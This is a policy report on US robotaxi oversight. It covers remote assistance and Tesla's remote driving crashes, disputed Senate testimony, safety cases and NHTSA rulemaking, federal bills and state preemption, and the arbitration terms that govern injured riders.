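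Tesla's staff may take "direct vehicle control" as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary first, and they cannot drive faster than 10 mph. Under SAE's definitions this is remote driving, so the car is not driverless while staff control it. Waymo's closest equivalent is its 2 mph tool.

Tesla has a good reason for allowing remote driving. Otherwise, a car stuck in a bad place would have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to come and move it, as dozens of Waymos did during the San Francisco outage. A remote driver could move the car 50 feet in about five seconds if the network still worked.

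The low speed also limits the danger. At 10 mph, a car travels about 15 feet per second. If the remote driver took one second to react and signals took 0.3 seconds round trip, as they do at Waymo's American centers, the car would travel 19 feet before it began to brake, about 4 feet more than with the same driver at the wheel. But Tesla did not tell Markey how long its signals take. The other companies can argue that delay matters little because their staff only give advice, but that argument does not work for remote driving.

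Tesla had described its remote staff in February, in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services in the state. Tesla (2026) argued that staff in the United States have better connections, know local road rules and ensure "reliability for safety-critical interventions". This wording is hard to reconcile with its later statement to Markey that its ADS is designed to do all the driving without remote help. In its comments, Tesla did not mention that the staff could drive the cars.

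Tesla also boasted that the San Francisco outage had not affected its Californian cars, but those cars had human drivers using a Level 2 system. The filing does not support EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), which treats it as an admission that the Austin service worked the same way. Tesla called the Austin service autonomous and explained that its Bay Area remote staff were a backup for Austin.

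### Crashes with a remote driver

Tesla's remote drivers had crashed at least two cars in Austin before Moravy testified. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes how, in July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help and a remote driver took over, sped up, and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade. ArenaEV gives the speeds as 8 and 9 mph, both under the 10 mph cap. Neither car had passengers.

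These crashes do not fit Tesla's description of remote driving as a last resort. According to Engadget, both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel. If so, the monitors could presumably have driven the cars themselves.

A third crash followed in Houston in May. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end street, and a remote driver trying to get it out drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). It was the first crash that Tesla formally coded as remote operation.

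By September, Motorhead had counted 43 crashes, five of which (12 percent) involved a remote driver. Remote driving surely accounts for much less than 12 percent of Tesla's miles, so it probably causes more crashes per mile than the software does. Crashes per takeover would be a fairer measure, since remote drivers take over in awkward places, but Tesla has not published the number of takeovers.

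Tesla did not mention the two Austin crashes to Markey. It skipped his question about crashes involving remote assistance, and its crash descriptions in the federal data were still redacted at the time. It made 17 of them public in May, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Waymo, which does not redact its crash descriptions, also declined to answer the question, five weeks after one of its remote assistants gave a wrong answer in Austin.

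### Moravy's claim about access from outside

At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Moravy how Tesla protects its cars from cyberattacks. Moravy answered that the controls for "go, stop, steer" are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*. He added that nobody had ever been able to take control of a Tesla. Seven weeks later, Tesla told Markey that its employees could drive its robotaxis from an office.

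The two statements may be compatible. Kim had asked about attackers, so Moravy probably meant that outsiders could not get in. There may also be a technical explanation. Tesla says the ADS must grant a remote driver access, so the driver's commands might arrive as requests that the car's own computer checks and carries out. In that case, nobody outside the car would connect directly to the steering or brakes.

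Even so, Moravy gave the senators a misleading picture. A person in an office could make the car go, stop and steer, however the commands reached it, but he did not mention this in his answer to Kim. His written testimony does not mention remote staff at all. Peña had told Kim a moment earlier that nobody could hack into a Waymo and "drive it remotely", which fits Waymo's practice better than Moravy's answer fits Tesla's.

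Tesla has not explained whether the ADS can still brake when a remote driver drives toward an obstacle. If it can, it failed to prevent the collisions with the fence, the barricade and the stump. Tesla also has not said what an intruder could do with a remote driver's login. Moravy said that two people must approve any new software for the cars, but Tesla did not tell Markey whether a remote takeover needs a second person's approval. Remote staff must log in with a physical security device and cannot choose which car they connect to, which should make an attack harder.

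Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* (2026) disputes Moravy's other claim, reporting that a hacker once gained control of Tesla's entire fleet. If so, Moravy's answer was wrong even if he meant only unauthorized access.

### How the seven companies compare

The table is based on the companies' letters. An asterisk marks details that come from Markey's report, mostly from his staff's later correspondence with the companies. No company disclosed how often its vehicles request help or how many staff each center has, and none provided copies of its internal policies. The last column therefore lists only other gaps.

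| Company | Location of remote staff | Driver's license | Remote driving | One-way delay | Also missing from its public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US | No | Not given | Crashes involving remote staff |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst* | Crashes involving remote staff |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions* | No | 300 ms to the center, 80 ms back* | Worst-case delay |
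| Nuro | United States | US | No | 200 ms* | Exact locations; worst-case delay; crashes involving remote staff |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, held for 3 years | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | Crashes involving remote staff |
| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | No, though its 2 mph tool comes close | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Worst-case delay; crashes involving remote staff |
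| Zoox | United States | US* | No | 333 ms at worst* | Exact locations; typical delay; crashes involving remote staff |

Only Motional answered the question about crashes directly, saying that its remote staff had not contributed to any crash or near miss. May Mobility and Zoox referred Markey to the federal crash reports. Motional's license exceptions are for a few people who cannot get a license because of a physical disability. This is reasonable, since someone who cannot drive may still be good at interpreting a street scene.

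A remote center in the United States does not guarantee a short delay. A signal from a Motional car takes 300 milliseconds to reach the company's center in Las Vegas, longer than Waymo's median for its overseas centers. The delay matters less for Motional because its cars typically have a person on board to supervise.

Most of these figures do not include the delay Markey asked about first, which was the time between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it, including any wait for a free assistant. Waymo came closest to answering, with an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. The others gave only signal times or no figure. A fast connection does not shorten the wait for an assistant, which was a large part of the trouble in San Francisco.

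Motional evaluates staff partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, so it must know how long its cars wait. Zoox says it tracks how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service, add staff or move work to another center if necessary. These steps would help in an event like the San Francisco outage, but Zoox did not say how busy its assistants must be before it acts.

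### The dispute over how often cars ask for help

In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that the companies advertise their vehicles as fully autonomous while hiding how often people intervene. The national database that Consumer Reports wanted would also cover "system disengagements". Regulators need the number of requests for remote assistance to calculate how often assistants make mistakes and to estimate how many assistants a city would need in a blackout.

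The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo said competitors would learn about its engineering progress and growth plans from the figure. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited trade secrets, security and privacy. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for old figures to be a guide, and that companies' figures are not comparable because nobody has standardized them.

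May Mobility's point about comparisons is the strongest of these. Waymo's cars resolve many of their requests before anyone answers, while May Mobility's assistants may be approving maneuvers outside the car's pre-approved behavior. A company whose cars request help as a precaution could therefore look worse than one whose cars proceed when uncertain. Publishing the raw number of requests might also encourage companies to make their cars request help less often, which would be dangerous around a stopped school bus.

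But this is a reason to adopt a common definition, not to keep the figures secret. NHTSA could, for example, require companies to count only the requests that held a car up until a person answered, and to report the number per 1,000 miles.

Partial figures can be misleading too. Motional told Markey that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent now. That could mean total interactions fell by 89 percent, if all other kinds stayed constant, or that the other kinds increased more than ninefold, if the total stayed constant. Motional presents the change as progress, and it may well be, but outsiders cannot tell without the totals.

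The trade secret argument is weaker, because an average reveals little about how the software works and the companies could give it to a regulator in confidence. Waymo objected partly because Markey might publish its reply, and Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss other ways of sharing sensitive information.

California has come closest to obtaining the number. Its utilities commission requires Waymo and Zoox to report when a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention, according to EVXL. These reports should cover many of the most serious cases, but not questions that an assistant answers while the car keeps moving. Tesla does not have to report any of this because its California service uses a Level 2 system with a driver. In 2025, Waymo and Tesla disagreed over whether such services should follow the same rules as driverless ones (Electrek, 2025).

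The commission's next set of rules seems unlikely to cover how often cars send requests for help. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed changes in September to permits, airport service and the disclosure of operating conditions, but it has no section on these requests.

Markey's AV Safety Data Act would not close this gap completely either. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the bill five days before he wrote to the companies. It would require them to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries, but apparently not requests that a remote assistant resolves without a stoppage. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have obtained a full count of requests from any of the seven companies.

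## The national framework the companies asked for

Markey wanted federal rules for remote staff, while the companies had asked the committee for rules about the cars themselves. Waymo's first request was that every developer document why its automated driving system (ADS) is safe, which federal law does not currently require.

### What federal law requires now

Manufacturers certify that their driverless cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), as they do for any other car. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not driving ability, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus can still comply with all of them.

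Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no special permission. Cars without them are harder to certify. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency's standards refer indirectly to a steering wheel but do not require one. They do require a brake pedal.

A manufacturer whose car does not comply can apply for an exemption, for example by arguing that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and explain its decision. The law limits most of these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2026 the agency granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), an alert from the law firm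 Holland & Knight.

NHTSA has also changed how it supervises exempted cars. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set one fixed list of conditions, if any, for a vehicle's whole life. It can now start with narrow permission and widen it later. For example, it might first limit a robotaxi to one neighborhood at low speed, then allow it in the rest of the city after a year.

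Under this arrangement, NHTSA can set conditions on where and how an exempted car drives, but a car with a steering wheel can use the same software without federal permission.

Companies must also report certain crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so these totals cannot be used to calculate crash rates. NHTSA is drafting a rule to make the reporting requirement a permanent regulation.

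### What Waymo, Tesla and the trade group wanted

Peña asked for a required safety case, a national repository of safety data, FMVSS that no longer require manual controls in cars designed to drive themselves, and passage of the AV Accessibility Act. Farrah supported all four on behalf of the trade group, but some of his versions were narrower.

Peña wanted the repository to include crashes and miles driven, and to be open to state regulators and the public. Farrah's version would record incidents and the states where automated cars operate, with a minimum damage threshold and strict protection for confidential business information. He did not mention mileage. A damage threshold would exclude Waymo's school bus violations, because none damaged anything.

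Reporting mileage would matter most for Tesla, because Waymo already publishes its own. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's account of the hearing, Moravy asked for updated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and a better-equipped NHTSA, while Farrah and Peña argued for safety cases. Tesla also has more to gain than Waymo from new equipment standards, because its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

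Farrah asked for more than Waymo did. He wanted developers to write cybersecurity and privacy plans, and he wanted Congress to let them carry paying passengers while testing cars that do not meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. He also asked Congress to change the law against disabling required safety equipment so that a company could lock a steering wheel while the automated driving system is driving.

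The accessibility request is modest. The bill would stop states from requiring a passenger in a driverless car to hold a driver's license, which would help blind riders. It would also order a study of pickup areas and other infrastructure. As Farrah describes it, the bill would not require any company to build a car that a wheelchair can enter. Peña told Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat who uses a wheelchair, that Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible rides but not in driverless cars. Consumer Reports argued that the market would not solve this problem and that Congress should require accessible design.

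### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its three parts are the company's claim about the car, evidence from test results and other data, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company claims that its car wrongly drives past fewer than 1 in 10,000 loading school buses in Austin. It argues that this can happen in only three ways: the car misses the bus's signals, sees them but drives on, or asks a remote assistant and gets a wrong answer. If all three together cause fewer than 10 failures in 100,000 encounters, the claim is true. The company then divides that limit of 10 among the three causes and collects evidence on each.

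| Cause of failure | Failures allowed per 100,000 encounters | Evidence | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car misses the signals | 4 | Recorded encounters with loading buses | 75,000 |
| Car sees the signals but drives on | 3 | Simulations, some repeated on a test track | 100,000 |
| Remote assistant gives a wrong answer | 3 | Checked answers to earlier questions | 1,000 |

The last column follows a rule of thumb in statistics. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The example assumes that the car asks for help in only 1 of every 100 encounters, so the assistants can be wrong 3 times in 1,000 and need fewer trials. If they were right 99 percent of the time, their mistakes alone would use up all 10 allowed failures.

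A skeptical reviewer could challenge this case on several points. The simulations might not include other drivers passing the bus, which apparently confused the Waymo in Austin on January 12. The company may have overlooked a fourth cause, such as a car detecting the bus too late to stop. The evidence can also become outdated when the software changes. Waymo's August 2025 software changed how its cars decided whether to wait for a bus, so earlier test results for the second row would no longer have been valid.

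Farrah proposed that a safety case describe the ADS, how it performs the whole driving task, the engineering methods behind it, its safety record, and how it detects and responds to crashes. The safety case would also have to give evidence of specific driving skills, such as responding to pedestrians and emergency vehicles, reaching a safe stop, and obeying local traffic laws, including those about school buses.

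Farrah's proposal would require the manufacturer to explain why its ADS poses no "unreasonable risk", but he gave no number or human benchmark, which leaves the standard to the company. The company would hand over the document only "upon request", so NHTSA would not have to approve it before the cars went into service.

### Waymo's twelve methods and the TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo already has a safety case. Peña told the committee that the company uses twelve methods to judge whether its system is ready for a given place and number of miles. Some are standard engineering practices, such as risk management, and Waymo developed others for automated driving. Waymo uses the safety case to test the assumptions behind these methods and the credibility of the evidence.

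Approval has three stages. The leaders of the twelve methods first check the system against internal criteria. A steering committee of senior managers then combines their findings and makes a recommendation. The Waymo Safety Board, made up of Peña together with the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives, makes the final decision. Peña said that Waymo does not release software updates or expand its fleet or service area without this review.

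By that account, the August 2025 software that made cars drive past school buses went through all three layers of the process. The process may still be useful, since no review catches everything and nobody knows how many faults this one has stopped. But everyone who approves a release works for Waymo, and the three executives who make the final decision are also responsible for running the business.

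The company answers this concern with outside audits. Peña said that TÜV SÜD, which also audited Waymo's remote assistance program, had confirmed that the safety case program follows industry best practices and ISO 15026, an international standard for such arguments. The standard mainly covers what a case should contain and how its parts fit together. An auditor using it can find a claim with no evidence or a missing procedure for updating the document.

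Such an audit does not establish that the cars are safe. Peña did not say that TÜV SÜD had tested any cars, repeated Waymo's simulations, or judged whether Waymo's internal criteria were strict enough. A company could have a well-organized safety case for a car that hits too many pedestrians, if it set its limit too high. Publishing the criteria, even without the software details behind them, would let outsiders judge whether they are strict enough.

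### Whether NHTSA could check a safety case

Cantwell had seen something similar go wrong in aviation. She warned the committee that "we cannot just rely on a checklist" and doubted that Boeing had understood software as well as it should have. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

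Peña pointed out that aerospace, nuclear power, oil and gas, and rail companies all use safety cases. But regulators often have a stronger role in those industries. In Britain, for example, an offshore oil platform cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The Boeing comparison is also worrying because the aviation agency had to approve the 737 Max before it flew and still missed the problem, while NHTSA does not approve cars in advance at all.

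A safety case that NHTSA sees only on request could still be useful. When Waymo's cars passed school buses, the agency had to send Waymo long lists of questions about how the software worked. With a safety case on file, investigators could have read the section on school buses and checked which assumption had failed.

However, the agency would need staff who can read it. The staff losses and the drop in recall investigations that Cantwell described suggest the agency has little capacity to spare. The drop in investigations may have other causes, and it covers all vehicles. The agency has remained fairly active on automated driving. NHTSA says its contacts with companies about reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

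Following up on crashes is different from finding the weak point in a safety argument before anyone is hurt. Cantwell cited the recall of 67 million Takata airbag inflators as proof of NHTSA's value, but that recall followed 28 confirmed deaths. Smith wanted the agency to hire hackers in the broad sense, meaning people who can take a system apart, notice what is missing and ask whether the conclusions follow. Farrah's group also supports more money for NHTSA, so the industry and its critics agree at least on funding.

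Smith also told the senators that safety is "a marriage, not a wedding" and that a safety case must be "robustly interrogated and routinely updated". Waymo can reply that it reviews every software release. But Farrah's list of required contents does not require a company to update its safety case or give anyone outside the company the job of challenging it. Congress could fix the first problem by requiring a new version with every major release. Outside scrutiny depends on either a larger NHTSA or independent reviewers whom the company cannot choose for their leniency.

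### Driving tests and NHTSA's own rules

Consumer Reports wanted enforceable performance standards even if Congress also required safety cases. In its December 2024 survey, 79 percent of American adults supported a "vision test" for automated cars, and two thirds wanted stricter safety standards for them than for ordinary cars.

A performance standard works like a driving test. NHTSA might require a car to stay stopped for a dummy school bus until the bus's lights go off, and any laboratory could check the result. But a company can prepare for a known test, and a few dozen tests cannot cover everything that happens on a street. A safety case can cover far more situations, but whether it is convincing is partly a matter of opinion. Using both would therefore work better than using either alone.

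NHTSA began work on performance requirements in March 2026. Morrison told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and that it hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The U.S. Department of Transportation promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. In September, according to Fischer, NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, which asks for ideas before the agency proposes a rule. The agency had already asked for comments on a similar subject in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), so progress has been slow.

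The companies' request to drop manual controls has moved faster. Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed that cars without such controls need no gear display, windshield wipers or defrosters, and that they be allowed to meet the braking standard without a pedal. The agency also wants to drop the requirement for mirrors. It expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once these changes are complete.

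That would save manufacturers time, but it would also end the conditions that NHTSA attaches to exemptions. If the equipment rules take effect before the competency standard, a car without a steering wheel could go into service with no federal check on its driving, just as a Waymo can today. Consumer Reports accepts equipment changes made through public rulemaking and prefers them to exemptions based on a car's "overall safety level", which it considers opaque. Its preference makes sense for wipers and mirrors, but the new rules would be safer if the competency standard took effect first.

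NHTSA may need Congress to change the law before it can require a safety case. Federal motor vehicle safety standards must by law be objective, and NHTSA could have difficulty writing an objective test for whether an argument is persuasive. On June 24, 2026, the United States voted for a United Nations regulation that requires a valid safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after cars enter service. The vote does not bind American manufacturers unless the requirements become part of US law.

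### The bills in Congress

Congress has been trying to write a national law since 2017. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that September. A Senate counterpart, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee but never reached a full Senate vote, partly because some Democrats objected to its safety provisions and to forced arbitration. House Republicans reintroduced their bill in 2020 and 2021 without success.

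Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act on February 5, 2026, the day after the Senate hearing. It would set safety standards, allow cars without manual controls and preempt state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Farrah said the bill included many of the industry's priorities.

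A House subcommittee approved the bill five days later, 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as co-sponsor and voted no, though she still expected both parties to agree on a law eventually. They had not done so by June. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reports that the full committee approved a broader vehicle safety bill in May, 48 to 1. That bill contained no major provisions on automated vehicles.

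Legislation on automated trucks got further than legislation on cars. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which handles commercial trucking but not car safety, approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 to 2 on May 22. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's rules for automated trucks and buses, though its title is misleading because only a committee had voted. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. That test is clearer than the industry's "unreasonable risk" standard, and Congress could easily apply it to robotaxis.

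The BUILD America 250 Act is the House's version of the surface transportation bill, to which the companies had hoped to attach a law on self-driving cars. The Senate remained behind the House. In June its Commerce Committee was reportedly drafting legislation for both self-driving cars and trucks, but no text appears to have become public. Several Senate committees share control of the transportation bill, and in Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026), the senators leading it blamed that arrangement for the delay. By late July, Transportation for America, a group that campaigns on transport policy, was predicting in *Extend the IIJA for one more year and potentially more* (2026) that no new transportation law would pass in this Congress.

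Smaller bills appeared in the meantime. In July Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, proposed national standards to keep automated cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

Congress avoided a lapse in road funding with a temporary extension, which Trump signed at the beginning of September. Kimble (2026), writing for a Wisconsin road builders' association, reports that the extension lasts through December 11. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed a national law on automated cars. Lawmakers could extend road funding again without passing one, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will expire.

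## State authority, liability and forced arbitration

If Congress writes a national law on automated cars, it will have to decide how far that law displaces state and local law, which is called preemption. Moravy wanted a path "consistent across all 50 states", Farrah wanted federal rules to complement state laws, and Smith warned against taking any power from the states. The outcome also matters to people hurt in crashes, because they usually sue under state law.

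### When the car is also the driver

Federal law usually governs the car and state law governs the driver, but this division is hard to apply to a car that drives itself. If a state required an automated driving system (ADS) to pass a road test before it carried passengers, the test would license a driver, which is the state's job, but it would also set a standard for a vehicle's performance, which is normally a federal job.

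A state can probably require such a test today. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, explains that the 1966 vehicle safety law bars a state standard only if it differs from a federal standard covering the "same aspect of performance". No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives, but NHTSA is working on one. Once it takes effect, the 1966 law would probably displace state tests of the same skills. The companies could therefore get a good deal of preemption even if Congress does nothing.

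### What the differences between states cost

State laws on self-driving cars differ. The companies argue that these differences create costs and uncertainty, which delay a technology that saves lives, and that Congress should therefore replace the state laws with one set of rules.

State laws differ on more than whether a car needs a driver. Cruz said that California makes companies turn over operating data, while Florida and Michigan do not. But Farrah wrote that many of the 26 state laws on deployment are alike in allowing Level 4 or 5 cars, requiring them to obey traffic law, and covering insurance and dealings with the police.

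The witnesses offered little evidence of harm from the patchwork of state rules. When Cruz asked about its risks, Moravy said it created "a lot of uncertainty" for Tesla in producing cars, then asked for more suitable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Those standards are already national, so any trouble Tesla has certifying a car without pedals comes from a federal rule, not a state one. Peña said fragmented state rules slow investment, but neither he nor Moravy gave a figure.

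Waymo has grown from six metropolitan areas to 14 cities since the hearing without a national law, so differences between state laws cannot have held it back much in states that allow its service. Smith pointed out that some companies prefer California for its certainty and others prefer Texas for its flexibility, and that Waymo chose both. A national law would still leave some local work. In *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, Peña explains that Waymo tests its cars in each new market with a specialist behind the wheel before it removes the human driver.

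Rules that require a driver do much more harm, because a robotaxi with a paid driver costs more than an ordinary taxi. New York, Massachusetts and Vermont, the three states Cruz named, have about 8 percent of the country's population. If Waymo's cars were as safe there as they are elsewhere, every million passenger miles that shifted to them from human drivers would prevent about 2.5 injury crashes. Preventing those crashes is the best argument for a national law, but it applies only if the law overrides those states' rules.

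Farrah told the senators that federal rules should "complement" the 26 state laws on deployment and leave them in force. Cantwell took this to mean that he did not believe in preempting states. But Congress could leave all 26 laws alone and still override the states that require a driver, because Massachusetts is not among the 26 and New York and Vermont presumably aren't either. Farrah asked for that kind of override for trucks, which would expressly allow them to operate in interstate commerce with no human on board.

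### What the House bill would displace

The House's SELF DRIVE Act goes further than Farrah's word "complement" suggests. NAMIC, a trade group whose members write 53 percent of American car insurance, criticizes the January draft in its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026). The draft appeared to bar any state law or "other provision" that limited the introduction of an automated driving system, as long as the manufacturer had developed a safety case. Latta, the bill's sponsor, said he did not intend to upset state laws on matters such as traffic, titling and licensing.

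The introduced bill contains exceptions for the states, but Smith listed a dozen questions about what they mean. One part bars states from prohibiting manufacturers from offering automated vehicles for sale, while another preserves state laws "relating to the sale" of such vehicles. Smith could not tell whether a state could require an ADS to hold the equivalent of a driver's license, or whether a city could require basic manual controls so that firefighters could move a disabled robotaxi. One exception seems to let a state require an attentive human to supervise the vehicle constantly. If courts read it that way, New York could keep its rule and the companies would lose the main benefit of the bill.

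The bill would stop states from prohibiting a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from introducing its vehicles into interstate commerce, but Smith noted that it does not explicitly mention their operation. This leaves unclear whether the bill would override California's November freeway ban. Waymo could argue that closing the freeways to its cars is a partial prohibition, and California could reply that it was regulating driving on its own roads. A court might need years to decide, and it could suspend the ban in the meantime.

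This supports Smith's warning that preemption could produce lawsuits instead of certainty and keep states from removing unsafe cars. NHTSA can order recalls, but Waymo's school bus recall took no cars off the road. Clearer drafting would help, but Smith says he has read many versions of preemption language over the years and never found its effect clear.

Smith also makes a political argument. He would "absolutely not" advise a community to ban automated cars, but he thinks people who keep the right to refuse them will be more willing to discuss them. He compares local control to a steam valve on a boiler. The weakness of this argument is that some communities will refuse the cars, and their residents will keep having crashes that robotaxis might have prevented.

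Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states demand more. States would keep their power to act against unsafe cars, but the companies would not get uniform rules.

### Cities, unions and insurers

According to Smith, local governments already subsidize robotaxis. Their staff give the companies maps of schools and information about emergencies, and first responders move stuck cars. He thinks local officials know more about the cars than almost anyone else because of this work, and that this is a reason to leave them some say.

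The unions agree with the companies that the present system is bad, but they want quite different changes. Regan (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, called the system "simply untenable" on behalf of the transport unions in the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. He asked for minimum federal safety standards and a qualified human operator on every vehicle used for public transportation. Cantwell said Teamsters in California had called for a ban on Waymo, though she thought the union's main worry was driverless trucks.

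NAMIC wants states to keep control of registration, licensing, insurance, road rules and liability. Cruz suggested that some insurers oppose national standards because fewer crashes would threaten their high premiums. Insurers have a commercial interest here, but NAMIC supports automated driving that improves safety, and its complaint about vague wording is much the same as Smith's. Smart Cities Dive reports that concerns about preempting state authority contributed to the votes against the bill in the House subcommittee.

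### What Moravy and Peña promised

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked who would accept liability if a software or hardware error caused a robotaxi crash. Moravy said Tesla would take liability for a software error in its automated driving system, much as a human driver does for a mistake, and Peña answered, "Likewise."

These promises do not specify who decides whether the software made an error. Moreno asked Peña whether Waymo would rely on binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a judge and jury. Critics call arbitration "forced" when a company makes customers agree to it before a dispute arises. Peña said this was not his area of expertise and offered to get back to the senator. He had given Cantwell the same answer about 15 minutes earlier.

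### A passenger who accepted the terms

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a truck. The passenger, who booked the ride through her own account, breaks her leg and has $80,000 in medical bills and lost pay.

An injured Waymo passenger will probably have to go to arbitration. Waymo's terms of service (2023) send most disputes to a single arbitrator, keep the proceedings confidential and rule out class actions. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for injury lawyers, confirms that the arbitration clause was still in the terms in March 2026. Cowan adds that an injured Uber passenger could sometimes sue the driver in court while arbitrating against the company, which a Waymo passenger can't do because the car has no driver.

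Tesla's arbitration terms are similar to Waymo's, but its compensation terms are much less favorable to riders. The table compares Waymo's terms with Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover rides with a safety driver.

| | Waymo | Tesla, with a safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a passenger who starts arbitration | Filing fee of up to $250, plus her own lawyer | Filing fee, refunded if she wins, plus her own lawyer and experts |
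| Opting out | By email within 30 days of first accepting the terms | By letter within 30 days of accepting them |
| Small claims court | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limit on what the company pays | The fare, but no such limit for injuries caused by its negligence or a defect | The fare or $100, whichever is greater, with no stated exception for injuries |

Under Waymo's terms, the passenger can still seek the full $80,000, while under Tesla's she would get $100 or her fare if the arbitrator enforced the limit. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits against people with serious injuries, but she would have to argue against it. Tesla's terms for its Austin robotaxis contained the same limit in June 2025, according to Slashdot's *Tesla Begins Driverless Robotaxi Service in Austin, Texas*. The limit is hard to reconcile with Moravy's promise to the Senate. Tesla could fix this by adding an exception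 like Waymo's.

The right to opt out gives riders little protection in practice, since few people think about lawsuits when they install a taxi app. A Waymo customer hurt in her second year of riding is long past the deadline to opt out. Tesla's clause also covers "any aspect of the relationship" with the customer, including earlier claims about its products. A Tesla owner who took one supervised ride and did not opt out might therefore have to arbitrate a complaint that Tesla had misled her about her own car.

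Waymo and Tesla both apply their terms to guests who ride with an account holder, but Cowan doubts that Waymo can always enforce them against someone who never clicked "I agree". The result could depend on whether the guest knew about the terms, had ridden often, or was a minor. Riders who book through another company's app may still have to arbitrate, because Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* also require arbitration of injury claims. Motional's *Uber Liability Waiver* extends that agreement to rides in Motional's robotaxis.

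Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and Waymo pays most of the arbitrator's costs. But confidential proceedings can keep other passengers from learning about a fault, and a ban on class actions makes it hard to prove a pattern. Smith thinks these terms are especially unfair to blind people and others who cannot drive, because they have the fewest alternatives. In a survey he cites, 60 percent of blind and low-vision people who mainly used ride-hailing reported discrimination in those services.

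States can do little about forced arbitration clauses, because the Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws against them. Congress could change that, as it did in 2022 for victims of sexual assault and harassment, who can now go to court despite an arbitration agreement. The House passed that bill 335 to 97. Cantwell told Smith that she would not allow the terms people accept for a game or an app to become the standard for cars.

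### A pedestrian who never accepted them

If the same robotaxi hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk who has no account with the company, he can sue in court because he never agreed to arbitration or to a limit on damages.

Cowan recommends making several claims at once. The pedestrian could argue that the company was negligent, for example by running its cars in unsafe conditions or supervising its remote assistants badly. The pedestrian could also argue that the ADS was defectively designed, that this particular car had a fault such as a miscalibrated sensor, or that the company failed to warn people about known limits. The company would hold much of the evidence, so Cowan advises lawyers to demand immediately that it preserve the sensor data, video and remote assistance logs.

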